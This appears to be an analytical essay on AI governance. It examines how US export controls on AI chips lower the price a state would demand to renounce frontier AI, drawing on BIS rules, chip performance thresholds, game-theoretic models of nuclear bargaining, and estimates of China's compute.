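# Export controls as a substitute for paying states to forgo frontier AI

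## What export controls deny, and what a deal for restraint would buy

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods and know-how abroad or require a license for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run AI, chiefly to keep those chips from China. AI governance researchers have discussed a different way to limit who builds the most powerful systems, in which a state agrees to restrictions and gets something in return.

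A state that renounces frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, gives up a chance of succeeding at it and may ask for payment. Export controls can stand in for part of that payment, because a state that cannot get the chips is less likely to succeed and so gives up less by renouncing. Governments did not adopt the controls for this purpose and justify them mainly on security grounds.

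### Why chips, and why a few countries can withhold them

Training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Developers get that compute by linking very large numbers of specialised processors. The AI company xAI had about 230,000 of them in its Colossus fleet in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP.

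A rival can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, but someone has to make, ship and install each chip, and a data center full of them draws a lot of electricity. Ansari calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable for these reasons, and export controls rely on it being excludable.

Few firms can make such a chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips that go into them, according to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic,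 Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how a TSMC packaging technique joins processor and memory, and how contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai assemble the finished systems. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the finest circuits.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of frontier models about 1,150. So a state that one model company turns away can try others, but a state that cannot buy EUV machines has no other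 supplier.

Akimitsu also explains that the scarce input in such a bottleneck is usually a small part of the final product's cost, so a higher price for it barely matters to the buyer. An export control does more harm because it cuts off the supply altogether. But the dependence is mutual. Gallium, a metal used in semiconductors and produced almost entirely in China, scores close to 9,800 on the same index.

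### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification, its destination, the end user and the end use, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) clarified. If it does, officials review the seller's application under a policy the rules set in advance for that type of case.

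That review policy can matter more than the requirement to apply. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a special reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for US exports to China and Macau of chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) forecasts 100 additional applications a year, on the reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial.

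The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sorts countries into groups. The most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in D:5. It also includes Haiti and Somalia, because BIS takes the group from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, which is unrelated to AI. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately.

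The presumption of denial also covers buyers elsewhere in the world whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Europe. For other applicants, the policy as of May 2025 was presumptive approval, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*.

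The controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving American ports, since TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rules can bring a foreign-made good under US control if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts even testing equipment as essential. The bureau's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) tabulates each rule as a combination of an input, a kind of product, and a destination or end user.

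An advanced processor that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan with American tools can fall under US jurisdiction without ever entering the United States. Whether the seller needs a licence still depends on the chip's classification, destination, user and use, but Washington can act on much of the supply chain without waiting for the other governments along it. The version of the jurisdiction rule for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

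### Total processing performance

To decide which chips to control, BIS needs a number for how powerful a chip is. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length},$$

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions; one such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts each of these as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Datasheets usually include the doubling already, so in practice one takes the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the number of bits. Where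 a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speed-ups that depend on data full of zeros do not.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the most convenient chip to compare others against. It performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second (the figure IFP uses), so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800. The later H200 has more and faster memory but the same TPP.

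| | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for export to China | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Main control threshold for a single chip | 4,800 | 0.30 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case review (January 2026) | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| B300, Nvidia's flagship of 2025 | 56,000 | 3.5 |
| Data-centre threshold for remote access (November 2026) | 12,000,000 | about 760 |

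(Remote access is the use of chips in a data centre elsewhere, usually rented through a cloud provider. The 4,800 threshold also has a companion: a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under the same control if it packs that performance into a small enough area of silicon.)

The B300's figure of 3.5 H100s is based on 4-bit arithmetic, at which the chip reaches 14,000 trillion operations per second, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026). At 8 bits, the leading format for training when IFP wrote in December 2025, it reaches 4,500 trillion, which gives a TPP of 36,000, or 2.3 H100s. IFP warns for this reason that TPP can mislead when comparing chips of different generations. TPP also leaves out memory, which often limits a chip when it runs a finished model, so the January 2026 rule sets a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth.

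### Denial and paid renunciation

Denial means withholding chips, computing services or models from a state so that it is less able to reach the frontier. The state does not have to agree. In paid renunciation, a state promises not to develop frontier AI in return for benefits.

Export controls only reduce a state's ability to develop frontier AI. They do not secure restraint, meaning a decision not to develop it. A state under tight controls may still be trying as hard as it can with older, home-made or smuggled chips. It breaks no promise by doing so, and it has no obligation to let anyone inspect its data centres. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield's description of the US chip controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", but the nuclear non-proliferation regime has inspectors. Ansari points out that the chip controls assume somebody can check who uses a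 chip after its sale and can spot diversion through third countries, but the controls themselves provide no means of doing either.

Export licences can carry conditions. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese buyer of H200s must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. These conditions apply to companies and concern who uses the chips, but the Chinese government has made no promise in return about what it will build.

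A deal can secure what export controls cannot. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols could draw states into international agreements. The benefits might be computing power and other resources for development, access to finished AI systems, or a share of the proceeds from AI. For inspection, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a scheme that would track every new AI chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. This is feasible because so few plants make the chips, which is also why denial is feasible.

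A promise of restraint that nobody verifies is only about as reliable as the state making it, and the hardware that would let outsiders verify how a state uses its chips is immature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to be in enough chips. According to the draft treaty's notes, a country could also join, build up its own chip industry while a member, and then withdraw. Paying a state in computing power adds to its ability to build AI, which is the opposite of what denial does. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing benefits may also spread dangerous capabilities or become a tool of coercion.

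The two approaches can also be combined. In the scheme that *How to Catch a GPU* describes, members would by default deny any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the regime, as a penalty for staying out. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends controls on chipmaking equipment because a later agreement would have fewer plants to monitor if fewer countries could make chips. On this view, the controls would make a future deal easier to inspect even if they did not reduce what a state could demand for its restraint.

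### What governments give as the reason

The US government first justified the controls on military grounds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites China's defence modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which applies commercial technology to military purposes. A year later, in the Federal Register (2023), BIS explicitly linked the controls to AI, saying that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. In December 2024, BIS described new foreign direct product rules as a way "to impair the capability" of certain destinations to produce advanced chips.

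By January 2026 the stated aims had widened to technological superiority and American leadership in AI. BIS said the conditions on H200 sales were partly meant to ensure that the buyer country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. A government that wants to stay ahead need not want the other side to stop, and it can relax a control whenever the lead looks safe or the sale looks worthwhile. Money has even moved in the opposite direction from a paid deal, since the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to itself (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

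No government presents its export controls as a replacement for compensation, and the official reasons above don't mention paying China to hold back instead. Whatever their motive, the controls still affect a bargain, because a state that cannot buy the chips is less likely to reach the frontier, and its chance of getting there is a large part of what it would be selling.

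## How lower odds reduce the price of restraint

A state that wants frontier AI can try to build it or can buy access to other countries' models. An attempt costs c, mostly for chips, electricity and engineers, and succeeds with probability p, the state's frontier odds. Let V be how much more the state's own frontier AI would be worth to it than bought access. If the attempt fails, the state has lost c and buys access anyway. So trying is worth pV − c more, on average, than buying access from the start.

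The price of restraint, m, is the smallest benefit for which the state would agree to renounce frontier AI. A state that gives up an attempt worth pV − c will want at least that much in return, so

$$m = \max(0,\; pV - c).$$

The price of restraint is zero for states that would expect to be worse off if they tried to develop frontier AI. They would hold back anyway, so they give up nothing by promising to do so.

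Chip controls lower p. They also raise c, because the state has to smuggle chips, link together more of the weaker ones, or build its own chip factories. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

| | p | V | c | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10% | $500 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Controls | 5% | $500 billion | $25 billion | 0 |
| Controls, and denial raises V | 5% | $700 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |

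Without controls, the attempt has a 10% chance of yielding $500 billion and costs $20 billion, so the state would want $30 billion to give it up. Controls that halve the odds and add $5 billion to the cost bring that price to zero. Of the $30 billion fall, $25 billion comes from the lower odds, because each percentage point of p is worth $5 billion when V is $500 billion. In the last row, denial has made the state value having its own AI more, so it would again want payment to give up the attempt.

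Benson and Wen (2011), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, describe denying states materials and know-how as one side of nuclear counter-proliferation and bargaining as another. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1976 that the emphasis had to shift from physical denial to incentives. In the formula, denial and incentives overlap because denial changes a state's incentive to try.

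### When denial is cheaper than payment

Controls have a cost of their own, which falls on the country imposing them. Its firms lose sales, its officials have to catch smugglers, and the target may retaliate, for instance by holding back a metal such as gallium. Call the total D. A government that relies on payment alone spends the full price, m₀. A government that uses controls bears D and, if it still wants the promise, pays whatever price is left, m₁. Denial is the cheaper course only if

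$$D < m_0 - m_1.$$

In the example, D has to stay below $30 billion, or below $20 billion if denial raises V to $700 billion.

Lost sales alone can approach these sums. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Reuters report from May 2025 that new US restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter. Four such quarters would come to $32 billion in revenue, more than the whole price in the example. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company that forgoes a sale loses only the profit on it and may find another buyer for the chips.

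The formula gives m as a single sum for a promise with no end date, but the cost of controls recurs every year. At an interest rate of 5%, $30 billion today is equivalent to $1.5 billion a year forever. Controls that must stay in place indefinitely to reduce the price from $30 billion to zero therefore fail the test if they cost more than $1.5 billion a year.

The case for denial is strongest when the same rules lower the price for several states at once. The denier then compares D with the sum of the reductions, and the cost of running a licensing system probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of countries on the list.

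But a state whose expected gain from trying, pV, was already below its cost, c, adds nothing to that sum. Take a small country with V at $50 billion, odds of 1% and a cost of $5 billion. Its attempt would be worth $500 million and cost ten times that, so the price of its restraint is zero with or without controls. A country that denies it chips saves nothing in payments and loses the sales. Haiti and Somalia, both under the strict chip rules, are surely in this position. It may still make sense to restrict sales to such a country, for example to stop its importers from reselling chips to a state that does have a chance.

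Denial also can't save more than the payment it replaces. Once m has reached zero, tighter controls only add a margin of safety. If they cut p to 2% in the example, with c still at $25 billion, V would have to exceed $1.25 trillion before the state could ask for any payment.

All of this assumes that controls lower p by a useful amount. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a summary of historical studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls significantly affected Soviet technological development.

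### Spaniel's model of butter for bombs

Political scientists have studied a similar bargain for nuclear weapons. The best-known model is William Spaniel's, which describes "butter-for-bombs" agreements, in which one state makes concessions (the butter) and another forgoes the bomb. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel recalls watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear program. Spaniel thought power politics would doom any such deal and set out to write a paper proving it, but the mathematics showed that such a deal could work.

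In the model, two states bargain again and again with no fixed last round. The rising state can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would give it a stronger hand in every later round. The declining state can make concessions to prevent that, or it can attack first. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, finds that the outcome depends on how credible each side's threat is:

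- If the declining state would really go to war to stop the program, the rising state does not build and gets nothing.
- If the weapons cost too much, the rising state does not build, whatever its rival does.
- In between, the declining state offers concessions at once, in proportion to what the program is worth, and the rising state accepts.

Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) gives the reason the rising state doesn't take the concessions and build anyway. The payments come in every period and stop if the state builds, so by holding back it keeps the payments and avoids the cost of the weapons. The payer has a reason to continue because the state will start building if the concessions end. In effect, the two sides split the money saved by not building the weapons.

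In the example from the AI formula, the timing of payment affects whether the state has reason to keep its promise. If it received $30 billion on signature, it could still make an attempt worth $30 billion and would have no further payment to lose. If it instead received a little over $1.5 billion every year, it would lose the remaining payments by cheating, so keeping the promise would be worth slightly more to it than breaking it.

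Denying a state chips moves it from the range where deals happen to the one where building costs too much. *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Game Theory 101's summary of Spaniel's argument, says that in this second range the declining state can concede nothing and the rising state still won't build. A state that cannot get chips may threaten to build frontier AI unless it is paid, but the payer can work out that the attempt would lose money, ignore the threat and pay nothing, which is the zero in the price formula.

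The formula and the model differ when building is cheap. Under the formula, a state that finds building cheaper can always ask for more. In the model, if building is too cheap, the rising state gains so much bargaining power that its rival loses interest in offering concessions, as the Duck of Minerva post explains. The cost has to be "small enough to be bearable but large enough to be unattractive". *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) concludes that making weapons more costly to build often leaves at least one side better off and neither worse off, and that the rising state itself sometimes gains. So moderate chip controls could in principle make a deal possible where none was before, and tighter ones could then remove any reason to pay for it.

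Controls that a state expects can do more harm to a deal than controls already in force. Spaniel identifies a commitment problem that arises when the rising state foresees losing the ability to build. The payer would like to promise future concessions, but the rising state knows they will stop once the threat has gone. Suppose the state in the example is offered $1.5 billion a year and expects new chip controls in two years to bring the price of its restraint to zero. It can count on roughly $3 billion from the deal, compared with $30 billion from trying now, so it will refuse and start building. The problem is acute when the payer also controls the chip supply, because it can then remove its own reason to keep paying.

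Benson and Wen's model shows how much payments for restraint depend on the threat to arm outlasting the deal. In their model, the weaker government secretly decides whether to arm, the stronger one attacks or makes an offer, and the game ends. When the weapon is worth no more than it costs, the weaker government doesn't arm and the stronger one offers nothing, which matches the formula with p equal to 1, since they assume that any attempt to arm succeeds. When the weapon is worth more than it costs, they find no equilibrium in which the weaker government arms for certain and collects a payment. If it expected an offer, it would avoid the cost of arming, and a stronger government that knew this would offer nothing. The stronger government makes concessions only when it can't tell whether its opponent has armed. Spaniel's deals don't need this uncertainty, because a state that stops receiving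 payments can start building in the next round.

It is harder to say how much of nuclear history the model explains. More than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (Spaniel 2019) attributes the difference to agreements. The count alone doesn't establish that, since some capable states may never have wanted the bomb much. Benson and Wen give Japan as an example of a state that places a comparatively low value on nuclear weapons, because of strong public opposition and American protection. Such a state has a low V in the formula, so its price could be zero, in which case it would forgo the weapons without any deal.

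### Where the formula is too simple

**Success comes in degrees.** The formula has a state either reaching the frontier or ending up with nothing, but an attempt that falls short can still leave it with a valuable model. Suppose the state in the example also has a 40% chance of building a system just behind the frontier, worth $50 billion more to it than bought access. That adds $20 billion to the value of trying, and the price without controls becomes $50 billion. Suppose next that controls halve the chance of reaching the frontier to 5%, but that the lost five points go to the second-best outcome, which now has a chance of 45%. Trying is worth $25 billion plus $22.5 billion, less the $25 billion cost. The price is then $22.5 billion, where the simple formula gives zero. (A state would ask for less if the deal let it go on building the weaker system.)

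Volpe (2018) argues in *Threatening Proliferation* that a state can extract the most for nuclear restraint when it first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb. Before then its threat is weak, and afterwards it has to do more and more to convince others that it will keep a promise of restraint. If something similar holds for AI, controls that push an advanced state back a little could lower the price of its restraint and also make its promise easier to believe. However, the equivalent step in AI is hard to identify because capability grows with each additional batch of chips.

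**The two sides may disagree about the odds.** In the example, the payer thinks the controls have cut p to 5% and sees nothing to pay for. The state thinks its engineers can work around the controls and puts p at 8%, which makes its attempt worth $15 billion, so it will turn down anything less. The state may be right, or it may be exaggerating to get a better price, and the payer can't easily tell which.

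Spaniel shows that under this kind of uncertainty, the payer's best offer can leave a real chance that the state goes ahead. Suppose the payer thinks a state's price is equally likely to be $10 billion or $30 billion, and that an attempt would do the payer $40 billion of harm on average. An offer of $30 billion is certain to work. An offer of $10 billion works half the time, so the payer can expect to pay $5 billion and suffer $20 billion of harm. That total of $25 billion is less than the $30 billion needed to be certain, so the low offer is better.

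A supplier can learn something about a state's capability by supplying it. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* models nuclear assistance as speeding up the recipient's progress but also giving the donor a signal of the recipient's proficiency, which helps the donor judge its other concessions. The signal can mislead, and a donor that wrongly concludes that a competent state is incompetent may cause proliferation. If the same is true of chips, a government that cuts off supply also loses one of its ways of estimating p.

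Even an accurate estimate for each state could miss what several could do together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could develop competitive frontier models by pooling their computing power and talent, although they would probably need to invest significantly more to keep up with the frontier. Each might have a price of zero alone but a positive price as part of a group, in which case adding up the separate prices would understate the cost of buying restraint from all of them.

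**A state may try to build frontier AI in order to bargain.** The formula counts only what the finished AI is worth. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) includes a model, written with Muhammet Bas, in which a nuclear program makes uncertain progress and its rival sees that progress imperfectly. They find that some states may invest as much to secure a better deal later as to get the weapons. Bas and Coe also find that deals struck late in a program have to be more generous than early ones. Suppose that spending $5 billion now gives a state an even chance of progress that would let it ask for $30 billion. The state would gain $10 billion on average after the cost, so it would want that much to forgo the spending, even if building frontier AI today would not be worth the cost.

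**Denial can raise V.** V is the difference between the value of owning frontier AI and the value of buying access to it, so it grows when access becomes less reliable. Suppose the state in the example values its own frontier AI at $800 billion and dependable access to foreign models at $300 billion, which gives the original V of $500 billion. If the state begins to doubt that access will last and values that access at only $100 billion, V rises to $700 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how US controls spread from chips to models, and how customers abroad lost access to one company's model before it was restored in July 2026. States may also want their own AI for reasons that no supplier can satisfy. Dennis and colleagues list technological self-determination among the motives for sharing AI's benefits, and a state that has just lost its supply of chips is likely to care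 more about self-determination.

In the example, a rise in V weakens the case for denial but doesn't overturn it. If the state lost all foreign access, V would rise to $800 billion and the price under controls to $15 billion, half the $30 billion the state could ask before. Denial would raise the price above $30 billion only if V exceeded $1.1 trillion. Lost access alone can't raise V that far, so the state would also have to value the AI itself much more, perhaps because it now saw the denier as an enemy.

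When m reaches zero, a state that weighs the costs and benefits has no reason to try, but it hasn't promised not to. It may still want something for signing a deal, since that would bring inspectors into its data centres and bind later governments. The formula leaves out these burdens. Meanwhile, the payer is less inclined to offer anything. Coe describes the same tension in military threats. If war became less costly for the United States, other states would have less reason to seek nuclear weapons, but it would also be less willing to offer them inducements to accept inspections and end their programs.

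The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that the agreement could work without every country joining. It says a coalition that controls advanced chips, the plants that make them and cloud access could deter and detect development elsewhere. Restraint would then depend less on the consent of the state concerned, but the coalition would have to keep detecting smuggled chips and hidden data centres in a country that had never agreed to inspections. If it missed enough of them that p rose back to 10% and c fell back to $20 billion, the attempt would again be worth $30 billion.

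## Chip controls and how far they have set other states back

China is the main target of the US chip controls and has come closer to the American frontier than any other rival. It is therefore the best case for judging whether the controls have lowered any state's odds of reaching the frontier by a useful amount.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

According to the Federal Register, the first rule, issued in October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and supercomputers. It also covered chipmaking equipment, to keep China from producing the restricted chips itself.

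In that first version, the control applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on the performance measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It covered link speed because linked chips constantly pass results to one another while they train a model. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but has slower links, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). It reportedly needed only a few thousand of them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes how DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the training software to make up for the slow links.

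In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls, and added a test of performance per area of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose fast memory makes it better at running finished models than at training new ones. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and a few months later it agreed to grant licences.

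Each time BIS set controls, it had to choose which features of a chip to limit, and Nvidia designed its next product for China to fit just inside the limits. So the controls always left China something to buy, though the H20 was much weaker than the H800.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and the January rule put this into effect. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, still face a presumption of denial.

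The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for the same chip shipped to China from anywhere else. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring it to the United States first. An independent laboratory there tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale.

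The detour also lets the government collect its 25% charge as an import duty, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a presidential proclamation put a 25% duty on importing these chips unless they help to build up the American technology supply chain. The duty would presumably apply to chips that enter only for testing on their way to China.

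The volume limit applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X has its own allowance. China may receive at most half as many H200s, measured by total processing performance (TPP), as Nvidia has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's first commercial shipment. The limit doesn't fix the ratio between the two countries' total compute, because it doesn't count the other chips either country buys. Sellers must also certify that their exports won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.

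Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the change in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by saying that selling the H200 under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

### What was licensed, shipped and let in

Licence records are normally secret, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish some. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could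 sell the same number to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), put the share going to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies at over 30%.

These were permissions, and the tables, dated 11 May, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Two months later Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

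The Chinese government was now the one limiting H200 imports. In January it reportedly told companies that it would approve them only in special cases such as academic research, but it later relaxed this a little. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. China's economic planning agency was deciding on each purchase separately and steering buyers towards keeping most of their chips in Hong Kong.

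By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had about 10,000 each on the mainland. The article also cites a July report that Beijing, reluctant to depend on American technology, might let in fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

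Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong can't have come from that quarter's licensed sales.

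Chinese companies clearly want more chips than they can get. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. If each card came in just under the 4,800 threshold, the order would equal about 900,000 H100s on paper, roughly as much as all the licences.

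Since January 2026, part of China's H200 shortage has been its own government's choice rather than a result of US controls, which makes the effect of the controls harder to estimate. The shortage of Blackwell chips is different, because the US government still bars their sale to China.

### Two ways to measure the gap

One way to check whether the controls constrain China is to count its chips. Researchers usually count in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit performance, as in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The research group Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the middle figure as roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million.

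The world had computing power equal to more than 15 million H100 chips in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI based this figure on chip companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates of sales. It had earlier put the American share of world compute at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 10%, and its figures for the end of 2025 were similar, according to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. An American share of 75% would be a little over 11 million, between five and six times China's 2 million. *US vs China* gives an older ratio of seven or eight, using Epoch AI's data for March 2025, but those data cover only 10–20% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters.

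Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. That is nearly as much compute as all of China had. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have added more than 40% to China's total, while the few batches of 10,000 that reached the mainland added a few per cent.

All these figures count chips by where they are or who owns them. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and nobody knows how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips would increase the compute available to Chinese developers by a third at the low end of that range and would close the gap at the high end.

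Chinese developers' statements fit the view that chips are holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. A developer that is behind has some reason to blame its hardware, but the prices Chinese buyers pay for servers suggest the shortage is real.

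Two US congressional committee chairmen drew the same conclusion after a classified briefing in April 2026. They said that the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had "strengthened America's advantage", according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026).

China looks much closer when the gap is measured by comparing the models themselves. Chinese models reached a given level of performance around seven months after American models, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which takes the figure from Emberson (2026). The gap in scores shrank as the controls tightened. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the best Chinese model 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in early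 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, a country with between a fifth and a sixth of its rival's compute is about 15 months behind in compute, but Chinese models were seven months behind. Chinese developers made up the difference, perhaps by using their chips more efficiently, renting chips abroad or training on the outputs of American models. National compute totals are also only a rough guide to what the best developer in each country can use.

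A short lag in early 2026 may also be weak evidence of what the later controls will do. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, and after the rules changed, companies could keep training with chips they already owned. China has been shut out most completely from the Blackwell generation, and by January 2026 one Blackwell chip, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue. If compute matters as much as the American side believes, the lag should grow as models trained on Blackwell chips come out. If the lag stays at a few months, the case for the controls weakens.

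### What would have happened without the controls

The effect of the chip controls is the difference between what China has and what it would have had without them. China might have had less compute than the United States even without the controls, since American companies started earlier and spent more. In that case the compute gap overstates the controls' effect. But China also has many engineers and a lot of electricity, so with free access to chips its models might have caught up by now. The controls would then account for the whole seven-month lag.

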